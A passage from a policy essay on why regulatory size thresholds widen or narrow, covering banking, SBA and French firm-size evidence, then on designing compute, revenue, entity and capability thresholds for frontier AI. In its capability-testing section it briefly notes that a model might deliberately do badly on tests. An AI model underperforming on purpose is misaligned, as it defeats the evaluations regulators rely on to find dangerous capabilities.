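Five factors might explain these changes: growth in whatever the threshold measures, pressure from firms near the threshold, a visible disaster, evidence that small entities can do as much harm as large ones, and who has the power to change the threshold. Each fits some of the rows, but none fits all.

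### Growth in the metric

When an exemption narrows without a vote, the cause is usually growth in the quantity its threshold measures. Inflation brought smaller and smaller stores under the labor board's jurisdiction and helped push about 50 more banks over the debit-card threshold. Training runs are getting larger, so more AI models pass 10^25 operations every year. For greenhouse gases, measured emissions jumped almost overnight when EPA began counting carbon dioxide, which boilers emit in huge amounts.

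Growth cannot by itself raise a threshold, but it gives people a reason to ask for an increase. They are often right that the number is out of date, but that does not determine the new number. Congress left the merger threshold alone for about 25 years, then raised it to slightly more than its original real value. The FDIC's new audit threshold likewise made up for 32 years of inflation. Other increases went much further. The FDIC raised the internal-controls threshold to more than twice what inflation justified, and Congress multiplied the automatic threshold for large banks by five after eight years in which prices rose about 15%.

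The explanation fails where growth in the metric poorly predicts how people use the exemption. Population growth should have made orphan drug status rarer, yet about half of new drugs now have it. Growth also had little effect at the $50 billion asset threshold for banks, perhaps because banks avoided crossing it, as they seem to have done at $10 billion.

### Firms that stop at the threshold

The best-known evidence of firms avoiding a threshold comes from France. A French firm with 50 or more workers must set up a works council, which represents the staff in dealings with management, and give it a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. The firm must also set up a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, and it faces higher costs if it dismisses ten or more people at once.

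*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these duties from the number of firms of each size. It uses tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, with the main estimates based on manufacturers in 2000. In most countries the number of firms with n workers falls smoothly as n rises, in proportion to n^−β. In France the pattern breaks at 50 workers, with too many firms of 46 to 49 workers and too few of 50 to 58. Above that the smooth decline resumes, but at a lower level.

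The drop in level shows how much the duties cost. In the model, better managers run larger firms, and a duty that raises the cost of each worker by a fraction t multiplies the number of firms well above the threshold by (1 + t)^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ)), where θ measures how strongly output rises with staff. The data gave a β of about 1.8, and earlier research suggested a θ of 0.8, so the exponent is −4. The best estimate of t was 2.3%, so the duties act like a 2.3% tax on labor and leave about 9% fewer firms at each size above the threshold. The implied tax depends heavily on θ, and is 0.7% if θ is 0.9 and 5.9% if θ is 0.5.

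Firms also tended to stay just below the threshold. About 12% of firms with 49 workers kept exactly 49 for two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. Garicano and colleagues put the total cost at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers and large firms lost, while small firms gained because they paid lower wages and escaped the duties. These totals treat the duties as pure cost. The economists argued that workers who valued the extra protection would accept lower pay in larger firms, but found no such drop in wages at the threshold.

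Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, challenged the idea that firms were staying small. Many firms apparently grew past 50 employees without reporting it. Tax records contain the staff numbers that firms declare, and the bulge at 49 vanished when the researchers counted employees from payroll records instead. The share of firms declaring fewer workers than they had rose from about 50% to about 70% at the threshold. Works councils also followed the declared number, with the share of firms that had one jumping from about 25% to 60% once a firm declared more than 49 workers.

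Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data and found a weaker break at 50 but a similar cost, because their method relies mainly on the lower number of larger firms. If Askenazy and colleagues are right, the damage to the economy is probably much smaller than 3.4% of GDP, since the firms did grow. The law still reaches fewer employees than it should, because thousands work in firms that should have a works council but do not.

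Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, avoid part of this problem by studying a Finnish payroll tax threshold that was later abolished. From 1973 to 2009, firms with more than €50,500 of annual depreciation (the yearly loss in value of their equipment and buildings) paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms below that line. The study found that the threshold reduced the number of firms above it by 18%. The shortfall extended to firms more than eight times as large as the threshold, because a firm that limits its growth one year starts the next from a smaller base. The researchers used data from before the reform to predict how firm sizes would be distributed without the threshold, and the prediction closely matched what happened after its abolition.

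Their simplest model shows how the effect builds up. Suppose 10% of small firms become large each year and 10% of large firms become small, so in the long run half of all firms are large. If a threshold deters one in five of the firms that would have crossed it, only 8% of small firms become large each year. The share of large firms then settles at 8/(8 + 10), or about 44%, about 11% fewer large firms than before. A count of firms just below the threshold would miss most of that loss.

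This kind of avoidance offsets some of the narrowing that economic growth would otherwise cause. It also leaves a group of firms at the threshold that share an interest in raising it.

### Pressure from firms near the threshold

Pressure from organized firms better explains why thresholds rise. Regional banks gained most from the 2018 banking law, and the European Commission justified its data-records proposal partly by citing companies with just over 250 staff. Opponents of California's AI bill won a fivefold increase in its revenue threshold before it passed.

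The same explanation fails for debit cards. Banks above $10 billion are well organized, but so are the retailers who gain from the fee cap, and Congress has never moved the threshold. Congress also hasn't raised the refinery threshold to cover the refiners just above it, a change that larger refiners and biofuel producers both had reason to oppose. Pressure seems to work best when the people a wider exemption would hurt are scattered or don't know about it. But in 1984 Congress narrowed the hazardous waste exemption over the objections of business groups, even though the people at risk from the waste were scattered.

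The size standards of the US Small Business Administration (SBA) allow a broader check, because the agency sets nearly a thousand thresholds and must review them all at least every five years. The standards determine which firms can compete for reserved federal contracts or get SBA-backed loans, and other agencies use them when they consider how a new rule would affect small firms. At the beginning of 2017, the SBA classed about 97% of US firms with employees as small, and those firms had about 30% of industry receipts.

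Industries have pushed for higher size standards since the Small Business Administration proposed its first set in 1956, when several complained that the limits excluded too many firms. The agency loosened them before publishing the final rule. Some members of Congress have argued instead that the standards include firms that are not really small. Yet the agency lowered only three standards in its two full reviews, completed in 2016 and 2023, according to CSIS's *What SBA’s New Size Standards Could Mean for Small Businesses* (2026).

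A proposal from August 2026 continues the pattern. It would replace the 978 existing standards with 338 broader ones and remove the current ceilings of $47 million in receipts and 1,500 employees. The limit for semiconductor makers would rise from 1,250 to 2,800 employees, according to SBA (2026). The limit for one category of computer services would rise from $34 million in receipts to $531 million, according to the law firm Pillsbury. About 114,500 more firms would count as small, an increase of 1.8%, and fewer than 200 would lose that status. The agency's analysis suggested that lower standards might suit 45 industries, but the agency decided against any reductions, citing the difficult economy of 2021–2024, according to Orrick (2026).

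The SBA's choice of index also favors higher size limits. Its original $1 million receipts limit from 1954 would be about $9.7 million today if adjusted only for inflation, but $30.6 million if also adjusted for productivity growth, as the agency now proposes. Supporters of the change argue that firms that outgrow the limit lose access to reserved contracts before they can compete with the largest contractors, so some turn down work to stay small.

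Brown, Denes and colleagues (2024), in *How Big Is Small?*, studied how earlier increases affected firms that were already eligible. After the 2010 law that required regular reviews, the agency raised 533 standards by at least 25% and lowered three. The average receipts standard rose from $10.3 million in 2009 to $19.5 million in 2017, while prices rose about 14%. The agency reviewed industries in a preset order unrelated to how well each was doing, so the economists could compare firms in industries whose standard had just gone up with firms in industries due for the same increase but still waiting for their review.

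After an increase in the size standard, revenue fell by 3.4%, or about $70,000 a year, at the smallest firms, those below half of the old limit. Compared with other firms in the same industry and year, the smallest firms received 15.6% less in federal contracts, and the larger firms that had just become eligible received 31.1% more. The total value of contracts in the industry did not change. More of the smallest firms closed, and industries became more concentrated. The study does not cover which size standard would be best for the economy.

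A wider exemption can therefore hurt the firms it was originally meant to help. The smallest firms had reason to oppose the increases in the limit, but each lost a modest amount and could hardly have known why, while a firm just above the limit knew exactly what it would gain. The finding applies only partly to exemptions from duties, because contracts are limited in number and relief from a duty is not. A small pharmacy keeps its exemption if FDA also exempts a larger one, though it may lose some of its cost advantage.

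### Disasters

Disasters have narrowed some exemptions quickly. About a year after contaminated steroid injections killed 64 people, Congress created a new category for pharmacies that make drugs in bulk. Two years after the Bhopal gas leak, Congress required thousands of smaller industrial sites to report their toxic chemicals.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 looked like a similar turning point. That month, the White House asked regulators to bring back liquidity rules, tougher stress tests and living wills for banks with $100–250 billion in assets, none of which needed a vote in Congress, according to ThinkAdvisor's *White House Proposes Tougher Bank Rules, New Tests After Crisis* (2023). Regulators then proposed stricter capital rules but did not finish them.

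Their successors have mostly gone the other way. The capital rules proposed in March 2026 would keep the tighter treatment of unrealized losses for regional banks but would ease other requirements, according to Covington's *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026). In June 2026 the FDIC proposed raising the threshold for its rule on planning for a bank's failure from $50 billion to $100 billion, according to Dodd Frank Update's *FDIC issues NPR revising resolution requirements for large regional banks* (2026). *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates that indexing the Fed's tiers to nominal GDP would raise them by about 42% and leave two banks, Synchrony and Flagstar, below the line for large banks. More than three years after the failures, the exemption for mid-sized banks may well end up wider than it was before them.

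Several differences between the two disasters could explain this:

- The injections killed people, while the government repaid every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank.
- Investigators could trace the deaths to a kind of company that no regulator clearly controlled. The bank's failure had several causes.
- Congress had passed the compounding law before public attention faded. The banking proposals were still unfinished when a new administration took office in January 2025.

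Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. Other exemptions, including Japan's for privacy and the US reporting exemption for mercury, narrowed without any single disaster.

### Evidence that small entities do harm

Scientific evidence was enough for mercury partly because it concerned one kind of substance. Evidence that small amounts can be dangerous usually leads lawmakers to set a lower threshold for the most dangerous category and leave the general threshold unchanged. This happened with the most poisonous wastes, sensitive data in Connecticut, and biological models in the 2023 executive order on AI.

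Such evidence has less often led to a lower general threshold. It helped lower the one for hazardous waste in 1984, but Australia's privacy exemption was still in place in mid-2026 after two official reviews had favored ending it. Governor Newsom's concern about small AI models also did not lead California to cover them.

Evidence can also emerge when nobody has to act on it. Wollmann found higher death rates after small mergers of dialysis companies, but the merger threshold kept rising automatically with the economy.

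### Who can change the number

Thresholds that only a legislature can change tend to stay the same for decades, as with debit cards, orphan drugs and Australian privacy law. Where an agency can change the threshold or the relief, changes are more frequent, and their direction can depend on who runs the agency. EPA lowered its toxic release thresholds in 1999 under one president and widened the use of the short form in 2006 under another. Relief for small refineries has swung even more sharply. Legislatures sometimes act quickly too, as when Connecticut cut its threshold three years after passing its privacy law.

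The power to change a threshold is therefore a better guide to how fast an exemption will move than to its direction. The SBA is the clearest example. It can raise or lower its size standards, must review them on a fixed schedule and uses a formula, yet it almost never lowers one. Brown and colleagues attribute this to its mission of helping small businesses, which would conflict with taking eligibility away from firms. EPA, whose mission is to protect health and the environment, used a similar power to lower the reporting threshold for mercury.

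Some laws set in advance which way an exemption can move. The labor board cannot raise its thresholds above their 1959 level, and the threshold for toxic release reports could only fall under its schedule. These rules worked because Congress wrote them before the affected firms could organize against each step.

### What a systematic test would need

The 22 rows in the table are not a random sample. Most are well-known American or European rules that people fought over, which makes it easier to find out what happened and why, but probably leaves out hundreds of exemptions that nobody has tried to change. The table can show that inflation, lobbying or a disaster can move an exemption, but not how often each does or whether most exemptions widen.

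A better test would start with every size threshold in force in one body of law on a given date, such as all US federal regulations in 1990, and draw a random sample. Labonte and Perkins's list of bank thresholds is a start for one industry. For each threshold, researchers would need to record every year:

- the number itself and its value after inflation
- how many entities the rule covers, and what share of the total
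- what share of the activity or harm it covers

Researchers would also have to date each lobbying campaign, disaster, scientific finding and scheduled review without knowing whether the threshold later changed. Otherwise they could too easily find a cause for every change and overlook disasters that didn't lead to one.

Even then, lobbying would be hard to separate from its effects, because firms lobby most when they already expect a change. The timing of the SBA's reviews was unusual because it did not depend on conditions in each industry, and a test would need more cases like that. The share of harm would be hardest to measure. EPA greatly overestimated even the number of large hazardous waste producers until it surveyed them.

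## Designing thresholds for frontier AI

Lawmakers cannot wait for such a study before regulating AI, but they can decide what a threshold is for before choosing a number. A threshold can spare small developers the cost of a rule, focus scrutiny on the most dangerous models, or keep the regulator's caseload manageable. One number can serve all three aims as long as only a few rich companies can train dangerous models. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that a compute threshold automatically exempts small developers, because the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

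The aims of limiting risk and limiting regulatory burden conflict as capabilities spread, because cheaper computing is a reason to raise a fixed threshold and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must take both developments into account. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, object that more efficient hardware changes only how many companies can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, not what that model can do. A regulator that raises a threshold because chips have become cheaper is accepting more risk to limit the burden.

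A revenue threshold best protects small developers, and a threshold that rises with the largest training run best keeps regulators' caseload steady. Finding dangerous models requires testing what they can do.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the best-known case for compute thresholds, though a limited one. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and a cloud company could confirm the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Using less compute to stay under a threshold generally produces a weaker model, which reduces the incentive to do so. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, which is itself only a rough guide to risk.

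They conclude that a crude measure should trigger only cheap duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. The test results should then determine whether the developer needs costlier safeguards. A developer that took precautions because of how much compute it used should be able to drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary. US environmental regulators similarly check a contaminant's concentration first and study the site in depth only if it is too high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools with different functions that cannot replace one another.

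The EU AI Act roughly follows this design, since a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The US state laws follow it less closely. In California, the duty to write a safety plan depends on the developer's revenue and the compute used, neither of which measures what the model can do.

A regulator with delegated power can adjust a fixed compute threshold as the technology changes, much as EPA lowered its reporting thresholds for mercury and lead. But adjusting the threshold helps little if the metric itself goes out of date. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform per second. The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that ordinary computers soon exceeded the limit and the Clinton administration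 had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the metric no longer distinguished supercomputers from ordinary computers, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

Training compute may follow the same pattern. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the initial training run, because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan cited estimates that the later stages took 10–20% of a model's training compute, and they expected the share to rise. The EU and California avoid this mistake by counting the later stages, but other problems remain. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a run that crashes and restarts counts twice, and how to count a model that keeps learning after its release. California, New York and Illinois could answer these questions differently, so a model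 might be above 10^26 operations in one state and below it in another.

According to *Beyond Training*, the thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses to answer questions, and even the most detailed published defense of the EU's approach treats this as an open problem. Developers can stay under a threshold by reusing parts of an existing model or enlarging one they have already trained, if regulators don't count the earlier training compute.

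These problems matter less for a first filter than for a final test. A filter can be set low enough to catch a dangerous model even when compute understates its abilities, and the harmless models it also catches need only a report and a test. The 10^26 threshold in the state laws is too high to work this way, since Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-5 fell below it.

### A threshold that follows the largest run

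A relative threshold needs a rule for updating. Kumar and Manning describe one in which the regulator would note the largest existing training run every three months, and any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute would face the duties. Belfield expected the 10^26 threshold to rise over time so that it would cover only a few systems (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). Heim and Koessler find some support for a moving threshold in the EU AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

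The closest precedent for a relative AI threshold is the US merger notification threshold, which rises with the economy and has exempted increasingly large mergers between local competitors. A relative AI threshold would likewise let exempt models become more capable, while the number of covered models stayed roughly steady. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

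A relative threshold also lets one company's decision greatly change which other developers are covered. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in Grok 4's unusually inefficient training run would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which GPT-5 exceeded by only about a third. The FDIC rejected indexing its audit thresholds to total bank assets for a similar reason. Since leading companies rarely publish their training compute, smaller developers could not work out the threshold unless the regulator announced it.

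A threshold based on relative performance avoids some of these problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model or system as one that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. The leading open-weight models trail by roughly three to ten months, so this definition would cover models such as Kimi K2.5 that fall below every current compute threshold. If progress slowed, however, it would cover only models at the very top, because last year's best score would be close to this year's. Brundage and colleagues add that companies find thresholds on compute, revenue or spending easier to predict, which helps explain why lawmakers prefer them.

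### Thresholds on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and suggest a law could use spending on compute instead or combine several tests.

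They argue that many of the risks come from the company as a whole. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a hostile government build its own powerful models, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of which crosses a compute threshold. A company-wide rule also spares the regulator from deciding when an updated model counts as a new one. A covered developer would regularly report dangerous abilities it had found in any of its models.

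US banking law already works largely this way. Silicon Valley Bank shows one of the dangers, because it grew faster than the trailing average the rules relied on. California's $500 million test has a similar lag because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose revenue rises from $100 million to $2 billion in one year does not become a large frontier developer until the next. Counting planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would reduce the delay.

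Spending is also a better measure than revenue for start-ups that rely on investors' money. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Companies might try to divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that bank, labor and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious.

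Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously, that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, a rule for the largest developers will miss models that could help many people do great harm. They argue that the rule would still be necessary because the frontier would have its own risks, but concede that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They doubt that strict limits on possessing powerful models would work, and worry about the effect on personal liberty. They most clearly support heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defense. An entity-based threshold thus works best at limiting the regulatory burden and caseload, and depends on other policies once small developers can do serious damage.

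### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability test would apply the duties to any model that can do something dangerous, whoever made it. An early version of California's SB 1047 had a similar test. It covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so its reach would have grown as training became more efficient. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, lawmakers replaced this test with the $100 million cost test, whose reach would have shrunk as training became more efficient.

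Capabilities are hard to measure. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's answers, and that a failed attempt does not prove the model lacks an ability. A company could choose easy tests, and a model might deliberately do badly. The tests also come too late to govern training, since nobody can test a model before it exists.

Developers define their own thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three companies' policies on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depended on how much extra harm a model could cause and OpenAI's on what the model could do, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. The companies often use private tests, so outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

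Anterola and colleagues tried to express the thresholds in a common unit, expected harm per year. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. If criminals make 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected harm is $20 million. If a model doubles the number of attacks and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $60 million, so the model adds $40 million. A further factor for how the developer releases the model is 1 for a public service, lower for restricted access and sometimes higher for open weights.

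The method makes the assumptions visible but does not show whether they are correct. Estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime range from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and many of the other inputs are guesses made for the study. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number. EPA had the same difficulty with individual hazardous wastes in 1980.

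Ball and Ramakrishnan add that companies have a reason not to look for dangers in their models if finding none exempts them from regulation. A reporting floor, which requires every developer above a low compute threshold to report, reduces that problem. The regulator or an independent tester could examine all models above the floor, whether or not the developer suspected a danger. ARI would start with a compute threshold and have the regulator switch to a capability definition later, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models.

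### Lower thresholds and individual designation

Some dangerous models may do badly on general tests, so Brundage and colleagues suggest separate triggers for particular dangers alongside a general one. The 2023 executive order took this approach by setting a lower compute threshold for biological models, much as environmental law sets a lower weight threshold for the most poisonous wastes.

Heim and Koessler are unsure that the biological threshold made sense. A kilogram threshold works because more of a poison does more harm, but researchers have less evidence that extra compute makes a specialized biology model more dangerous, and the quality of its data may matter more. These models also need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones, so a threshold low enough to include them could cover many university laboratories. A threshold on access to especially sensitive data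 might reflect the danger better, though regulators would have to define which data count.

Regulators have more flexibility when they can designate individual models or companies. The European Commission can do this for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a version for laboratories, modeled on the special rules for the world's most important banks. It would apply to a laboratory whose failure could do wide damage because of its models' abilities, its share of computing power or the number of businesses that rely on it.

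Designation depends on a regulator noticing the model in time and being willing to defend its decision. None of the designations by Dodd-Frank's council of regulators lasted, and Mehta notes that the council tightened its designation rules in 2023 and proposed partly reversing them in 2026. A regulator that learns of models only from public announcements would usually act after an open-weight developer had released its model, when nobody can recall the copies. Designation is much stronger when combined with a low reporting threshold.

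Regulators also need a way to release models from the duties. The Institute for Law and AI points to US chemical law, which treats a substance as new until EPA adds it to a list of known substances. A similar list for AI would let a model leave the frontier category once regulators understood its abilities, though the model could still be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant exemptions quickly.

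### Three developers over three years

An example shows how the designs differ. A rich laboratory trains a model with 10^27 operations and quadruples the size of its run each year. A low-revenue laboratory, funded by investors, always uses a fifth as much compute as the rich one. A small firm trains a new model every year with 3.7 × 10^25 operations, one twenty-seventh of the rich laboratory's first run. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, so after three years the small firm's model matches the rich laboratory's first one.

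| Operations | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory | 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 6.4 × 10^28 |
| Low-revenue laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| Small firm | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| Threshold at a tenth of the largest run | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

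For the capability test, suppose the rich laboratory's first model is just capable enough to trigger the heavier duties, and every developer above 10^25 operations must report its model and submit it for testing.

| Design | Rich laboratory | Low-revenue laboratory | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10^26 | Covered throughout | Covered throughout | Exempt throughout |
| A tenth of the largest run | Covered throughout | Covered throughout | Exempt throughout |
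| 10^26 plus $500 million in revenue | Covered throughout | Lighter duties only | Exempt throughout |
| Capability test above a 10^25 floor | Heavier duties throughout | Reports at the start, heavier duties from year 1 | Reports at the start, heavier duties from year 3 |

Only the capability test ever covers the small firm. Under the fixed threshold, the firm's run is always a little more than a third of the size that would trigger the duties, even as its models improve. Under the relative threshold, the firm's run starts at the same fraction, but after three years the threshold is about 170 times the size of the run. A laboratory that used an eleventh of the rich laboratory's compute would also escape the relative threshold, even though after three years its run would be almost six times as large as the run that made the rich laboratory's first model dangerous.

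The revenue test works worst for the low-revenue laboratory. After three years, that laboratory trains with about 13 times the compute of the rich laboratory's first run but is still subject only to the lighter duties. ARI's spending test would probably cover it from the start, because a run half the size of the low-revenue laboratory's first run cost more than $100 million in 2024.

The example leaves out the many other developers, so it doesn't show the main drawback of the fixed threshold, which is that a growing number of unremarkable models exceed it. The capability test avoids imposing heavy duties on all of these models, but it requires the regulator to test every model above 10^25, which is an even larger group.

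The reporting floor would also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a model as capable as the rich laboratory's first would need less than 10^25 operations after a little over four years. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain, that would take two years. For the test to keep working, the floor would have to fall about as fast as efficiency rises.

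Covering the small firm in the third year prevents little additional harm if others have already released equally capable open-weight models. It does more good if the larger laboratories have kept such models behind safeguards, because the small firm's model could then be the first that capable that anyone can download. Society may also have better defenses by then, which Heim and Koessler argue can justify lowering a threshold more slowly than algorithms improve, or even raising it.

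### Review dates, defaults and published counts

These thresholds need regular review, and the law must specify what happens if a review is missed. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to set new compute thresholds by January 1, 2027, but would have kept the old ones in force if the agency missed the deadline. Anyone who preferred the old thresholds would therefore have had no reason to oppose delay. The 1984 hazardous waste law had a stronger default, because rules written by Congress would have taken effect if EPA failed to act.

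An AI law could use the same method for its reporting floor. It could require the regulator to publish a decision every year, and cut the floor to a third of its level if the regulator published none. Developers just below the floor would then have a reason to press for a decision instead of a delay, and the regulator would have to justify keeping the old number. An automatic cut could go too far if training stopped becoming more efficient, and might bring in hundreds of harmless models. That mistake would impose little burden if the only duties were a report and a test, but a larger one if they included outside audits. An automatic cut therefore suits a reporting floor much better than a threshold for heavier duties.

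ARI's blueprint sets a fixed review cycle and would have the law expire nine years after it takes effect. An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider the thresholds, as the five-year renewals of the drug-fee law do. Drugmakers want that law renewed because their fees pay for faster drug reviews. AI developers would have less reason to want their duties renewed, so if Congress deadlocked, the law could lapse and leave every developer exempt. The blueprint does protect the safety standards while the law lasts, since no review may allow a lower margin of safety than the one before.

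Published counts of models and developers would show whether the threshold needs to change. The most useful would be the number above each threshold, the number between the reporting floor and the main threshold, and how many models in that range turned out to have dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers have rarely known how much harm a size exemption leaves out, and the last figure comes close to measuring it. The counts could also reveal bunching just below the threshold. Kumar and Manning warn that a government that underestimates these counts may hire too few staff or burden too many developers.

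The counts would be only as accurate as developers' reports. Heim and Koessler consider compute verifiable because cloud companies can see how much a customer uses. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing law has an independent technical way to check reported figures, or to detect unreported runs or runs split among several data centers. A regulator could start by comparing developers' reports with cloud companies' records, although this would not work for developers that own their data centers.

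### Separate thresholds for reporting and heavier duties

Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter duties should have higher thresholds appears in proposals for international limits on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Three set one compute threshold for licensing or monitoring and another, 100 times as high, for a ban. Two of these start monitoring at 10^25 operations and ban runs above 10^27, and the third uses 10^22 and 10^24.

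A gap of that size protects small developers from the heaviest duties and gives the regulator notice of models approaching the upper threshold. It also makes the increase in duties less abrupt, as EPA's middle category of hazardous waste producers did. For AI, the upper threshold would work better as a capability test than as a second compute figure, because the small firm in the example is dangerous in its third year without ever using much compute.

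Separate thresholds are becoming more necessary because the proposed duties are becoming heavier. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported on December 4 that Congress was considering three serious frontier AI bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Requiring approval at a low threshold would delay the release of hundreds of ordinary models. If only a reporting duty applied at that threshold, the regulator could use the reports to find the few models that need approval.

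### Authority that survives a court challenge

A US regulator that changes a threshold should expect a lawsuit, as the EPA found with its greenhouse gas permits, and courts now defer to agencies less than they did then. The Institute for Law and AI illustrates this with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had set up energy rules for "small" motors, and in 2010 the Energy Department defined these to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. A court found the law ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today the court would decide for itself which definition fit the law better.

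Congress can avoid much of this risk by expressly authorizing an agency to define "frontier model" and update the definition. Deciding how broad to make that authority is harder. SB 1047 would have let the state agency change only the compute numbers. A federal law written that way would leave an agency without a workable definition if a new method produced dangerous models with very little training compute. Export officials faced a similar problem when their measure of a supercomputer stopped working.

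Very broad authority also carries legal risks. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court used in 2022 to strike down an EPA rule on power plants, an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. The Institute for Law and AI imagines an agency that has used a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of AI. A court might rule that a general power to set "technical conditions" did not clearly allow the change. The Supreme Court could also revive the nondelegation doctrine, which stops Congress from handing over its lawmaking power without guidance. The Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both in 1935, but Justice Gorsuch has argued for a stricter test under which Congress makes the policy decisions and agencies fill in the details.

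These risks favor a specific grant of authority over a vague one. Congress could set the starting numbers, explicitly let the regulator change both the numbers and the metric, and list the evidence it must consider, such as gains in training efficiency and the results of capability tests. Congress could also name capability tests as a permitted metric, to avoid later disputes over whether the law implicitly allowed them. The EU has already done part of this in Article 51, which lets the Commission change the compute threshold and supplement it with other indicators.

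Procedure also limits how quickly a US agency can act. The agency normally has to publish a proposal, answer comments and wait at least 30 days before a final rule takes effect. This can take from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules usually adds several months. Congress could set a deadline or shorten these steps for threshold changes. Agencies can already skip some steps for good cause, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait for an export rule on AI chips.

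### How often to change a threshold

Developers have good reasons to want stable thresholds, since they must know before training begins whether to hire testers and secure their computers. Frequent reviews also give lobbyists more opportunities and let each new administration rewrite the rule, as happened with small refineries. A stable threshold is easier for other states to copy, and easier to enforce because nobody has to work out which version applied on a given day.

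However, a fixed threshold soon exempts more capable models. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the most capable exempt model gains the equivalent of a 3-fold increase in compute between yearly reviews and a 27-fold increase between reviews three years apart. Reviewing every six months would only reduce the drift between reviews from 3-fold to about 1.7-fold. Yearly reviews therefore prevent most of the drift, and more frequent ones add little unless progress speeds up. Heim and Koessler recommended checking at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating. A regulator could monitor that often, but normal US rulemaking would be too slow to change the threshold each time.

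Mehta proposes at least one scheduled review a year of the information that laboratories must report, with a faster process when a new kind of danger appears. The same timetable would suit thresholds. The FDIC's indexing likewise allows an adjustment between scheduled ones. For AI, a test showing that a model below the main threshold has a dangerous capability could trigger an early review.

A law can also give developers some certainty without freezing the threshold for everyone, by holding each training run to the compute threshold in force on the day it begins, even if the threshold later falls. Developers might rush to start runs before a planned cut, or keep adding to an old run to stay under the old rule, so the protection would have to expire after a year or so. The protection should not extend to the capability test, because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability halfway through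 training can still add safeguards before releasing the model.
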